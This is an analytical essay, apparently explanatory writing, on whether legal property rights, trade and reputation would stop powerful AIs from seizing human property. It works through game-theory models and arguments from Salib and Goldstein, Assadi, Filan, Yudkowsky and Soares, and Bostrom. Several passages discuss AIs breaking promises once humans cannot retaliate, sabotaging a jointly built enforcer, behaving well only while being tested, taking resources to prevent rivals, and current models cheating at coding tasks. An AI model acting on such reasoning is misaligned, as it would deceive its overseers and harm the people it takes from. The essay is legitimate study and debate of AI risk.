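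A successful attack gains 5,000 and ends the game. Each trade gains each side only 3, but they can keep trading, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001 and the total is still growing. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace is more profitable than war as long as neither side can foresee an end to the trading.

They ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more rounds are needed. That holds only for a patient AI. If the AI discounts by a factor of δ per round, a gain of 3 in every round is worth 3/(1−δ) in total, which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, no matter how many rounds there are. Rounds can be short, though. An AI with a δ of 0.95 per year would stay peaceful if there were at least 86 rounds a year, or about one every four days, so a year's trade with humans has to be worth roughly 5% of what the AI could get by destroying them.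 That is easy to imagine while the AI depends on human factories and power stations, but much harder once it has its own.

In this case, G in the respect condition is 4,997, because the attacker gains 5,000 and gives up that round's 3. L is 3 per round, and q is 1. The AI loses the trade because it has destroyed its trading partner, so nobody else has to notice or draw any conclusion. This version of the argument therefore relies on L. The prospect of losing trade could restrain a single AI with no peers to watch it, as long as that AI gained enough from dealing with people.

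Each side must also expect the other to keep the peace. If humans are about to attack, the AI still does better to attack as well, so war remains an equilibrium. The more the AI values trade, the greater the risk of attack it should tolerate. If it values all future trade at 10,000, it should hold back unless it thinks the chance of a human attack is above 5/6, but at 5,001, a chance of 0.1% is enough to make it strike. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would reduce this suspicion even if they left the payoffs unchanged, because granting them would signal that humans meant to trade.

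Proponents of this view cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on countries found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. All of these groups could do each other serious harm, so the findings are weaker evidence about an AI that could win a conflict with little loss to itself.

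### Why not rely on reputation alone

In episode 44 of AXRP, his podcast about AI risk, Daniel Filan asked Salib why contracts were needed at all. A thief in Britain had recently taken Filan's phone, and going back there to pursue it would have cost more than the phone. Most purchases are also too small to be worth a lawsuit, but companies still deliver, partly because cheated customers complain in public. Filan suggested that an AI making many small deals would have much the same reason to behave.

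Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot but, like Richman, he thinks much of its effect depends on the law. As things stand, a developer could empty its AI's digital wallet, and the money would legally be the developer's anyway. He asked Filan to imagine Apple in that position. It couldn't enforce a large contract or stop people who know its bank passwords from taking its money. It couldn't even complain if someone demanded 10,000 iPhones and threatened to burn down its headquarters. Some trade might survive on reputation, but Salib expects it would be in small, close groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly, like the ranchers Ellickson studied. Filan guessed that his own informal arrangements work out about 80% of the time, which isn't reliable enough for building a large company.

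This is a good reason to think that contracts would increase L. If strangers can make large deals safely, there is more trade, and an AI that starts a war has more to lose. But a court might still be unable to make a very powerful AI pay. In the vaccine example, cheating brings 2 instead of 5 only because the court can collect. If the AI could ignore the judgment, it would be back in the prisoner's dilemma, and its only reason to deliver would be to get more deals later. In that case, the contract would add little to an ordinary reputation for delivering.

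### How powerful the AI can be

Salib and Goldstein make their argument only for AIs of moderate power. Humans can control a weaker system such as GPT-4 without offering it anything, because they can turn it off. An AI that could overpower humanity reliably and easily, and had no use for people, would act the same whether or not it had rights. "We are dead either way," they write. Moderate power is the wide range between these two cases, centred roughly on human ability.

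They think an AI could be far more capable than any person and still be in that range. It could disregard the cost of a war only if it were almost certain to win without wrecking what it wanted or giving humans time to destroy it out of spite. In Filan's interview, Salib gave the example of the United States and Guatemala. No army could stop the United States from seizing Guatemala's resources, but an invasion has costs, and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee.

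The cost of war may deter both sides from fighting without protecting much of what the weaker side owns. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40% of the total to each side, and both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning were 99%, war would be worth about 79% to it, and it would have no reason to accept less. Peace would still be better for both sides, but humans could keep at most about 21% of the total, even if they owned nearly everything at first.

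To keep AIs in the moderate range, Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could let an AI keep its property only if it did not improve its own capabilities without human oversight. They also suggest that humans could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt humans.

### If human work loses its value

Trade between people and AIs could continue even after AIs become better than people at everything. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would lose her $500 of work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Economists call this comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to look after its servers so that it can use the chips for something more valuable than running maintenance robots.

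Whether trade and secure property would protect humans depends heavily on what the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Filan also worried that people could have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. If a day of someone's work saves the AI $8 worth of chip time, the AI will never pay more than $8 for it. His other doubt was that explaining a job to a person might take the AI more effort than doing it. Salib accepted that either could happen and wanted much more research on how likely they are.

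His argument needs both sides to be unsure when the trade will end. If they knew the date, peace would break down in the last round, and therefore in each earlier round back to the present, as in Selten's chain-store game. Filan pointed out an odd consequence, that it might be safer not to find out how long human work will stay valuable, or at least not to tell the AIs. He also worried that one side might strike early to gain an advantage, or that the AI would use what it gained from trade to prepare for war. Salib advised being "medium worried".

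People could still sell land and minerals after their work had lost its value, but only until they had none left. Under this argument, the AI would then have no reason to respect the property of someone living on savings, though Assadi thinks it would still have one.

### The fear of being next

Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He imagines a future in which AIs do all the work and humans live on the income from land, shares and other property. To explain why the AIs would let humans keep their property, he asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska.

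Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a civil war. They don't, partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that every other owner would wonder who was next. People would stop working for and investing in things they might lose, as he believes they did in Russia after the Bolsheviks confiscated private property. Even owners whose property stayed safe would find less to buy. AIs that took everything from humans would damage their own economy in the same way, even if the humans had contributed nothing to it.

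On this view, secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that everyone keeps to because they expect everyone else to. Respect for it doesn't depend on a human instinct. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherer groups commonly make successful hunters share their kills, and have ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered those who refused. If humans came to respect property because it was useful, AIs could too. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and spend its income on paperclips, and it would have reason to do so if it couldn't win a revolution alone. Assadi refers readers to the economist Robin Hanson's 2009 piece "Prefer Law to Values". In keeping with that title, he expects people to be safe if AIs depend on the same law, whether or not they share human values.

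Assadi's version relies on q, the chance that observers react. Humans may supply nothing that the AI would miss, so L has to come entirely from the other AIs. L could be enormous, because those AIs produce everything. But they will change how they work and invest only if they see taking human property as a danger to themselves.

### Would useful AIs protect useless owners?

In episode 48, a February 2026 interview with Assadi, Filan doubted that AIs would see taking human property as a threat to their own. Filan argued that property rights are valuable because they encourage people to produce things, so if humans produce nothing, AIs could stop respecting humans' property and still respect that of everyone who does produce. An AI that was still doing useful work would see that it was in the protected group. Filan also didn't think Alaska was a good comparison, because Alaskans could put up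 some resistance and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place.

Assadi replied that a useful AI won't be useful forever, and that a rule that only those who work may eat is bad "for anyone who's planning to retire at some point". He described three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from least to most able. The A AIs do simple work and save some of what they earn. Once newer AIs do that work better, the A AIs will be in the same position as the humans, with property but no useful work. If the AIs have already established that they can rob anyone who is useless, the A AIs will be the next victims, so they should object when it happens to humans. The B AIs should object for the same reason, and so should the C AIs if they expect better ones to follow.

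This clever answer makes AI progress a source of protection, because the sooner an AI expects to become obsolete, the more the danger should affect its decisions today. But the AI also has to expect that it will still exist, and have some use for its savings, after its work has lost its value. An AI whose developer deletes old versions has no such future to protect. Assadi's proposal is for AIs with lasting goals of their own, so it would presumably have to protect them from deletion too.

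Retired AIs may also differ from humans in important ways. Filan pointed out that developers can record everything an AI learned from, inspect its workings more easily than a brain's, and design it to be easy to upgrade. An AI that expects upgrades has less reason to fear becoming useless, and so less reason to care what happens to those who already are. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan thought that would be harder, because evolution did not design brains to be upgradable. Assadi thought human upgrades didn't have to be as easy, as long as people with a lot of property to lose could afford them. Both men called this part of the discussion speculative.

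Filan then supposed that some AIs would never become obsolete. In his example, they do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40%, and humans do none. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might respond to an attack on humans with something like a general strike, or at least demand higher wages. Filan answered that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck those computers first. He added that some simple, repetitive jobs may always suit small, cheap AIs, so strong AIs that destroyed them would just have to build more. Filan and Assadi disagreed about how well owners would guard valuable computers, and left that question open.

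Assadi's second reply implies that a strike is less likely. If the strongest AIs will always need small ones, the small ones can see that they are on the safe side of Filan's line. They could punish an attack on humans but would have little reason to see it as a threat to themselves. The AIs with the most to fear from such a precedent are those that will soon be dispensable, and a strike by them would do the least damage.

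### What has to be true of the AIs

Assadi says his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another arrangement. He considers three alternatives: property for a single superintelligent AI, property only for those with superhuman powers of coordination, and property for AIs but not for humans.

Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain a dominant AI, but he thinks one is unlikely to emerge. His view is based on r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. If AIs do the research, better software also means more research, so when r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last and progress explodes. Assadi thought there was about an even chance that r had been above 1 in recent years. But he expected returns to fall during an explosion, because there would be no time to build more chips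 or collect new data from the outside world. When he last revised the essay, in January 2026, he put the chance of an explosion at 5–10%.

Assadi expects AIs to enter the economy gradually. Their skills are uneven by human standards, so they will replace people in some jobs long before others. In the meantime, they will work in human companies, under human law, and accumulate property of their own. By the time human labour is worthless, AIs will depend on a system of ownership inherited from humans. His argument is weakest if a separate and very powerful society of AIs meets human society suddenly.

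The AIs must also be imperfect at coordinating with one another. If they could all make binding promises, they could agree to rob only humans, and none would have to worry about being next. Assadi doubts that greater intelligence would make this possible. Perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal because each has secrets it can't safely reveal, or because they can't bind their future selves. AIs could show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. They could jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them might secretly give it a weakness to exploit later.

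Assadi also doesn't think that humans would be in danger just because AIs coordinated better than they do. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and it doesn't rob him. But courts and police also protect the seller, so it's hard to tell how much of his safety comes from Amazon's interest in secure property.

If there are many AIs, one of them may take human property even if each is unlikely to. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of doing so, perhaps through bad judgment. If 100 such AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one does it is about 39%. The others would then have less reason to hold back, since confidence in property would already be damaged. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to prevent it. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if people followed his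 advice and about twice that if they didn't. Even if they do follow it, he expects wars and revolutions to continue and some owners to lose their property in them.

Assadi also thinks AI wages would give developers an incentive to build AIs that willingly share their income, because developers could not otherwise earn back their costs. Filan objected that a developer who could build such an AI could also build one that left people alone. Assadi agreed that people would hardly need secure property if developers could keep doing this forever. But he expects AIs' values to drift over many generations and wants people to have some protection when that happens.

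The remaining possibility is that AIs would recognise only other AIs' property. Assadi sees no particular reason for them to separate themselves from humans in this way, because groups can divide in countless ways and most divisions never lead to war. He considers alliances that include both humans and AIs just as natural. He thinks the division between humans and AIs would become important if humans kept AIs as slaves, since slave revolts have often ended in the killing of free people in general. This is another reason he wants AIs to have rights. His critics reply that AIs could respect one another's property and still take from humans, with or without a grievance.

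## The view that AIs would honour one another and still take from humans

Assadi's argument depends on AIs treating a theft from humans as a warning about their own property. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt they would. The farmer in If Anyone Builds It can take his hens' eggs without alarming his neighbours, because they know this has no bearing on whether he would take from them. Humans never recognised a dodo's claim to its island, and until fairly recently they often ignored the property of people from other cultures.

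The same reasoning applies when other AIs are unsure which type of AI they are dealing with. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that an AI would take from anyone, a 60% chance that it would take only from humans, and a 30% chance that it would honour everybody's holdings. It then seizes the four owners' data centre. This rules out the third type, so the chance that it is a danger to other AIs rises from 10% to 10/70, or about 14%. A trading partner that could accept the first risk can probably accept the second. If the other AIs had never expected any AI to honour what humans own, they would learn nothing from the seizure. But if they had thought it 60% likely that this AI honoured everybody and only 30% likely that it took just from humans, the danger would rise to 25%. So taking from humans damages an AI's reputation most when AIs usually leave humans alone.

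Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs agreeing on what belongs to each of them and promising not to touch the other's things without a deal. They have no need to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, if humans couldn't put up much of a fight. Adding it would cost both of them a great deal. (All this assumes that there are several powerful AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares think a dominant AI may well emerge instead.)

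### What AIs could use instead of reputation

In Kreps and Wilson's model, entrants study the incumbent's record because they can't see its type. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may be able to see each other's types by inspecting each other's minds. If that proved too hard, AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read. Or two AIs could oversee the building of a third that both trusted to represent their joint interests. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the supplement, they suggest that the two would gradually hand power to the third until it could carry out the deal itself.

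They also cite research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they both work. In the standard analysis of a one-off prisoner's dilemma, both players betray each other, however clever they are. In a 2014 paper, MIRI researchers studied programs that could read each other's source code before choosing. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. They do so without repeated play or any information about each other's past.

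A related program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but it betrays certain "suckers", such as a program that cooperates no matter what. A person who can't read an AI's mind can either trust it blindly or refuse to deal with it, and an AI that acted like PrudentBot would exploit blind trust. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AIs to run on formal proofs, which stand in for other kinds of good reasoning in these models.

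If AIs could do something like this, the AI that seized the data centre could let the others check that it did not intend to seize theirs, and they would have little reason to care how it had treated humans. The four owners couldn't make the same check. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could neither design a trustworthy mind themselves nor tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

### A city that belongs to mice

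Suppose the founders of a city give most of its property to mice and put them in charge. The mice are ordinary and make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. The law tells the human residents to obey the mice and to use the property for their benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power. They can't predict when the revolution would happen or what form of government would follow, but they don't think they need to, because an arrangement so far from matching what each side can do won't last.

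The example is an answer to people who won't doubt that humans could stay in charge of AIs until they hear a detailed story of how AIs would take over. It is a good argument against the idea that a legal title protects its owner even if nobody enforces it. But the mice are rulers as well as owners, while the humans in Assadi's proposal only have to keep their property. He told Filan that AIs would come to control most property anyway, because they would earn more than humans and invest their earnings. Mice that owned one warehouse in a human city would have less worth taking, though it's not obvious who would defend them.

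Babies can't defend their property any better than mice can, but they often keep it because adults love them, were once babies themselves, and live under courts that supervise trustees. Whether the helpless keep what they own therefore depends on whether the strong have some reason to put them in a protected category. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for AIs to do this for humans.

### When a promise stops paying

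Humans might try to get a promise from an AI while they are still stronger than it. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a young AI that doesn't care about people but could still be shut down. People let it grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to give them a good share of the universe's resources. Once the AI is too powerful to punish, it would keep this promise only if it still benefited from doing so or was disposed to keep promises anyway.

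People often keep promises to someone who can do nothing more for them. The standard explanation is that our ancestors dealt with the same partners repeatedly and needed a good reputation. Genes that made people honest only when their long-term reputation was at stake could hardly have evolved. A general dislike of lying and cheating could evolve more easily, and it sometimes makes people keep promises even when they lose by it. An AI that could work out how much its reputation would benefit it in each case would not need this general dislike. It could keep its word for as long as doing so benefited it and then stop, like the ordinary borrower in the last round of the lending game.

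The last round can come without an announcement, when it becomes clear that one side is now too strong for anyone to retaliate. Yudkowsky and Soares give this explanation for some of the treaties that European powers broke with Native Americans. In the respect condition, this means L has fallen to zero.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that has every reason to want an honest deal, because a reckless rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill both humanity and this AI. Even if the AI could bind its future self, humans couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what it would later want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer needs to be at least 80% sure that it works. A clever salesman sells working cars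 to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. An AI might similarly keep its word to anyone able to tell whether it would, and break its word to humans.

There is also some doubt about who made the promise. Few adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four, and a superintelligence might regard its younger self in the same way. (Yudkowsky and Soares don't think any of this entitles people to cheat first. They object even to promising ChatGPT a $2,000 tip that the user has no intention of paying.)

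The argument is convincing about an AI that keeps promises only because doing so benefits it, but developers may be able to give an AI a disposition to keep them regardless. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, agrees that superintelligent AI could well cause human extinction, but suggests that people might design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. If that worked, the AI would restrain itself even when it had nothing left to gain from being trusted.

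Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals if their training makes them talk like honourable people and this character still controls most of what they do. They expect this to fail as AIs get much smarter. They think even an AI trained specifically to keep deals would end up wanting something that only resembled keeping deals, just as people want ice cream although evolution was selecting for reproduction. This is a prediction about training, so we can't use game theory to check it.

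A disposition to honour deals can also extend to some parties and not others. Yudkowsky and Soares note that promises appear on the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, but that not every known culture expects people to keep deals with strangers and foreigners. An AI that learned honour from humans might also learn to limit it in this way.

### Could AIs really check one another?

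Guive Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, which is a good objection to using FairBot as a model of real AIs. If AIs have to predict each other from past behaviour, they still have reputations to protect.

But an AI could test another without understanding how it works. Assadi told Filan that before starting a business with someone, he would love to simulate that person in a thousand situations to see whether he would commit fraud. Anyone with a copy of an AI's network could do roughly that. If the copy behaved honestly in a thousand independent trials, the tester could be 95% confident that its rate of fraud in such situations was below about 0.3%. However, the copy might realise it was being tested and behave well for that reason. Assadi thinks people could be tested too, through digital copies of their brains. Filan expected this to be much cheaper for AIs.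 Assadi thought that might be a reason not to employ humans, but not enough of a reason to take everything they owned.

Pointing to the opacity of neural networks also doesn't answer the farmer example. The farmer's neighbours can't read his mind, and they still don't think he will rob them. If AIs have to rely on reputation, they may judge how an AI treats other AIs separately from how it treats humans. Assadi's reply therefore weakens the claim that AIs could do without reputation, but it doesn't show that a reputation for robbing humans would worry AIs.

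His second reply, that one builder could sabotage the jointly built third AI, also has some merit, because a hidden flaw could greatly benefit whoever planted it. Handing over power slowly would limit the early losses, but a saboteur could wait to exploit the flaw until the third AI controlled nearly everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think this kind of sabotage is possible. They warn humans against relying on safeguards that an AI helps to build, because an AI clever enough to make them robust could also make them easy to bypass later. Unlike Assadi, they expect AIs of similar ability to catch each other. But even on Assadi's view, a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the third AI properly, and humans would be the least able to.

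Commenters on *on owning galaxies*, an online essay about whether property would survive superintelligence, debated a similar point. One objected that inspectors could collude, miss what an owner was hiding, or make false accusations to gain an advantage. Another answered that superintelligent owners could jointly design an inspector that wanted to stay neutral and was clever enough to notice when someone was fooling it. They could also design the factories that made them, or the factories that made those factories, to verify that their promises were binding. The first commenter accepted that this could let them cooperate without a central authority, if they could prevent cheating that far back.

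### Amazon, ants and pigs

Filan suggested that AIs might have forms of organisation that people couldn't understand, as ants can't understand a company. Assadi's third reply is that the ice cream seller doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure either, but he can still own a cart and sell from it. On this view, each party takes part at the level it can understand, provided that both started out in the same system of property.

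That is a good answer to the idea that AIs would have to exclude humans just because humans couldn't follow their more complicated dealings. But it doesn't explain why AIs would keep the simple level open to humans if they gained nothing from it. Unlike Amazon, a group of AIs might also be able to overrule the courts.

Assadi expects AIs to make deals with humans because humans can understand offers. Animals can't, so he doesn't think our treatment of them is a useful guide to how AIs would treat us. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, who suggests that people might hire ants to clean the insides of pipes if ants could understand wages. He would also give mosquitoes artificial blood if they could agree to stop biting in return.

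Filan then brought up pigs. They can't understand a contract, but they have some grasp of not wanting to be killed, and people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't respect a rule against killing among themselves. Filan pointed out that Assadi's argument had always depended on the middle party's fear of a stronger one, not on the weakest party's good behaviour. By that logic, people should spare pigs so that future AIs will spare people.

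Assadi answered that most people have never thought about future AIs, while AIs will know that better ones are coming. That is a fair distinction, but people who work on AI risk already think about future AIs constantly. Filan's impression was that they are more often vegetarian than the general population, though most still aren't. Assadi said that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. This is only an anecdote, and pigs, unlike humans, can't hold shares or employ lawyers, but it shows that people can expect a stronger party to arrive and still not change how they treat a weaker one.

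Filan also thought it would be an odd coincidence if humans had already made the last great leap in coordination, after language and trade. The only candidate he could name for the next one was simulating partners. Assadi thought the next leap might never come, or that AIs left behind by it would side with humans. He accepted that meetings between very unequal groups have sometimes ended terribly, but thought this mostly happened when the groups had no shared legal system.

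### Whether owning capital would help

*On owning galaxies* criticises the idea that shares in AI companies will one day be worth moons and galaxies, which it attributes to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others. The essay accepts that many AIs might uphold one another's property because doing so would take fewer resources than war, but adds that "we wouldn't be parties to their agreements." It also suggests that a superhuman AI could get people to legally sign away everything they own. Reputation would protect people less against this than against open theft, because other AIs would see only valid contracts.

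Owning shares in the same company as humans does not by itself give AIs a reason to object when the humans' shares are taken. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, of which humans own 400 and AIs own 600. If the AIs cancel the human shares and the company is otherwise unharmed, each remaining share entitles its owner to about 67% more. The AI shareholders therefore gain from the theft unless it harms the business or makes them fear for their own shares.

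One commenter argued that property is much older than human law. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied contests in which an animal can fight for a resource or give way. A population in which owners fight and intruders retreat can do better than one in which every animal always fights. The commenter also cited tracking data showing that wolf packs largely keep out of each other's territory. If creatures this simple can respect boundaries, perhaps any intelligent creature would.

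Maynard Smith's model is better support for AIs respecting each other than for AIs respecting humans, because an owner's willingness to fight deters an evenly matched intruder but not a much stronger one. Suppose winning a territory is worth 10 and losing a fight is worth −20. An evenly matched intruder can expect 5 − 10 = −5 from fighting, so it retreats. An intruder that would win 99% of the time can expect 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7, so it fights. Similarly, wolves respect the boundaries of other packs, but not those of the deer that live inside them.

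In reply to the essay, the blogger Scott Alexander said property might survive, though he didn't predict that it would. He agreed that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* similarly doubts that today's owners of capital will stay on top, and among its reasons are human extinction and a change so great that property loses its meaning. But Alexander thought future AIs might follow their developers' written instructions much as a good remote worker would, serving users and obeying the law. The new economy could then grow out of the old one, with money still worth something.

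Those AIs would honour human property because their developers had trained them to, whether or not taking it would hurt their reputation with other AIs. Another commenter objected that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't really absorbed their instructions. Alexander answered that he wasn't claiming current models were already fully aligned, only that if people survive, it may be because developers kept trying to align AIs this way and eventually succeeded.

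## Whether a single AI without peers has anyone to impress

Reputation can restrain an AI only if other parties' reactions matter to it, and those reactions matter less as the AI becomes more powerful relative to them. An AI that respects property because its developers trained it to would do so whether it was alone or one of many.

### As the others lose the power to hurt it

The AI in the earlier example earns 60 a period in normal times and could still earn 50 if everyone else boycotted it. Suppose the whole economy normally produces 100 a period, so everyone else gets 40. A permanent boycott would reduce the AI's earnings by 10 a period. At δ = 0.95 the respect condition multiplies this loss by 19, so a boycott that is certain to follow deters any seizure worth less than 190.

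If the AI builds its own power stations and chip factories until a boycott would leave it with 59, the boycott deters only seizures worth less than 19. Once the AI can earn 60 without anyone's help, L is zero and any gain is enough to make it seize property.

The AI's minmax payoff can keep rising after that. If the AI could seize half of what the others have and hold it against all of them, it could guarantee itself 80. No equilibrium gives a player less than its minmax payoff, because the player would switch to a strategy that guaranteed it. So the others could keep at most 20 between them, however patient the AI is and however closely they watch it.

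| AI's minmax payoff | Largest one-time gain that a certain boycott deters | Most that everyone else can keep per period |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 190 | 50 |
| 59 | 19 | 41 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 80 | none: the AI no longer accepts 60 | 20 |
| 99 | none | 1 |

The folk theorem still holds for an AI in the bottom row, but it has almost nothing left to apply to. An agreement that costs such an AI more than 1 a period, compared with owning everything, can't be an equilibrium. (The table assumes that the total stays at 100. If the others could wreck things before losing them, the AI's minmax payoff would be lower and they could keep more.)

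Both camps accept that reputation wouldn't restrain a single AI without peers. Guive Assadi writes that an AI able to kill everyone and "bootstrap nanotechnology in three days" would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything". It wouldn't need the existing economy, and nobody would be left to learn from the theft. In the respect condition, L and q would both be zero. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to take from humans even when other AIs are watching, so they would hardly expect more restraint from one without peers.

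However, an AI that nobody can defeat may still depend on people, for example to repair its power lines. It also may not know that it has no peers.

### People who are still useful

An AI might still depend on people to mine copper or replace transformers for some years after it became too strong to defeat. If it emptied the four owners' data centre, those people would notice and fear for their own houses, and they could stop work. The AI might threaten them instead of paying them, but threats work badly when a job is hard to check.

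This protection ends when robots can do the work. Like the borrower in the lending game, the AI would have a reason to keep a clean record only until then.

People who feared they were next might also turn to sabotage, which would raise L just as a strike would. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi told Filan that weak groups can often hurt strong ones even when they lose, as insurgents do. Filan added that people would have more to destroy if the AIs' possessions were more valuable, though AIs might also be much better at guarding them. Assadi left the point open and didn't base his argument on it.

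Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep human work worth something. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses two imaginary countries to explain what this leaves out. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If they trade 30 of Freedonia's buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

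The calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist and keeps its land. Freedonia gains only one hour from the trade, so if Sylvania's fields would save it two hours every time, it does better to take the fields. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses from being sent to the glue factory once people had cars. It also didn't guarantee that Europeans would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land.

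Patience doesn't help Sylvania either. Land pays its new owner in every period, just as trade does, so a more patient Freedonia values both more highly. If a seizure brings in g every period from now on, G is g/(1−δ), and the respect condition reduces to

g ≤ δ·q·L.

With g = 2 and L = 1, no δ between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition. For anything that yields a lasting income, such as land or a power station, the outcome depends on whether the yearly gain is smaller than the yearly loss.

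### Copies, delegates and successors

A dominant AI would probably run as a great many copies. It would depend on them to operate its factories, and they would see everything it did. But if it took a weaker party's data centre, copies that shared its aims would have wanted that too, so they would have no reason to punish it.

Delegates whose aims differ from the AI's might object if it took what humans own. Suppose the AI trains a smaller system to run its mines and promises it some computing time of its own. The smaller system might well take how the AI treats human owners as a clue to whether it keeps promises. But the AI could replace a mine manager that stopped work, or train one that took no interest in humans. A delegate has real power over the AI only if the AI can't easily replace it, and such a delegate is close to being a peer.

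A more capable successor would have the power to take from an AI that has no peers. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin (2021) proposes a deal between humans, AIs and all later intelligences that would encourage each to preserve the life and values of the earlier generations that created AI. Say an AI would gain 100 by taking from humans and lose 1,000 if its successor later did the same to it. Leaving discounting aside, it should hold back if doing so would cut the chance of that loss by more than ten percentage points.

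It isn't clear why an AI's restraint toward weaker parties would lead its successor to show it the same restraint. The successor can't gain anything from its maker by being grateful. It might want to set an example for its own successor, but if everyone knows that some AI will be the last, that AI has nobody to set an example for. The AI before it then has no reason to set one either, and so on back to the first, as in Selten's chain-store game. The first AI could also avoid the problem by giving its successor the same aims it has, if it knew how, or by not building one.

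### An AI that isn't sure it is alone

Suppose an AI has found no equal but can't rule one out. A government may have secretly built one, or an escaped system may be hiding. Taking what humans own would gain the AI 100, but if a hidden peer turned against it, the AI would lose 1,000 a period. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, the multiplier on that per-period loss is 19.

The AI does better to respect people's holdings if it thinks the chance of a hidden peer that would react is above about 0.53%. At 1%, its expected loss from taking them is 19 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 190, which is enough to deter it. At 0.1%, the expected loss is only 19, so it does better to take them.

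The AI can look for peers. If it starts with a 1% estimate that they exist, and a search with a 90% chance of finding them turns up nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to about 0.1%, which is enough to reverse the decision. But an empty search is no evidence against peers that are certain to evade it. For those, the AI has only its initial guess, and neither it nor anyone trying to predict its behavior has a record of past cases to check that guess against.

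The AI also has to guess how a peer would react. If only one peer in five would care what happened to humans, the 1% becomes 0.2% and the expected loss falls to 38. Some peers might reward the AI for taking humans' property, either because they want a ruthless ally or because they give way to an AI that has just shown force, as entrants do in the chain-store game. If there is a 1% chance of a peer that would punish the AI and a 0.6% chance of one that would reward it equally, the net expected loss is 76, and the AI takes the property.

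Rivals that nobody has built yet raise similar problems, and they are further off. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rival will appear in 50 years, learn what the AI did to humans and reduce the AI's payoff by 1,000 a year from then on. With an annual discount factor δ of 0.95, the expected loss today is about 15. At 0.99 it is about 605, so a very patient AI would hold back in some cases where a slightly less patient one would not.

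That also assumes that the rival finds out. The AI might control every archive by then, and there might be no human owners left to complain. More importantly, the AI could try to prevent any rival from appearing. People would need chips, electricity and laboratories to build one, and the AI could take these. Fear of future rivals might therefore give the AI a stronger motive to take human property than to honour it.

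### Distant civilisations and simulators

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers much stranger observers in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He thinks humanity probably exists within a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, other superintelligences, gods, or whoever runs the simulation, if we live in one. His reasons include the argument that we may well be simulated and the likelihood that a vast or infinite universe contains many advanced civilisations.

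The operator of a simulation could see everything the AI did and switch it off, so the AI would not really be dominant. But the operator might have reasons not to interfere, for instance if that would defeat the simulation's purpose. A distant civilisation might never see the AI, but Bostrom suggests that it could still influence the AI by predicting the AI's actions and adjusting its own conduct in the places it controls. This could matter to an AI that cared what happened in those places, but not to one whose goals concerned only its own part of the universe.

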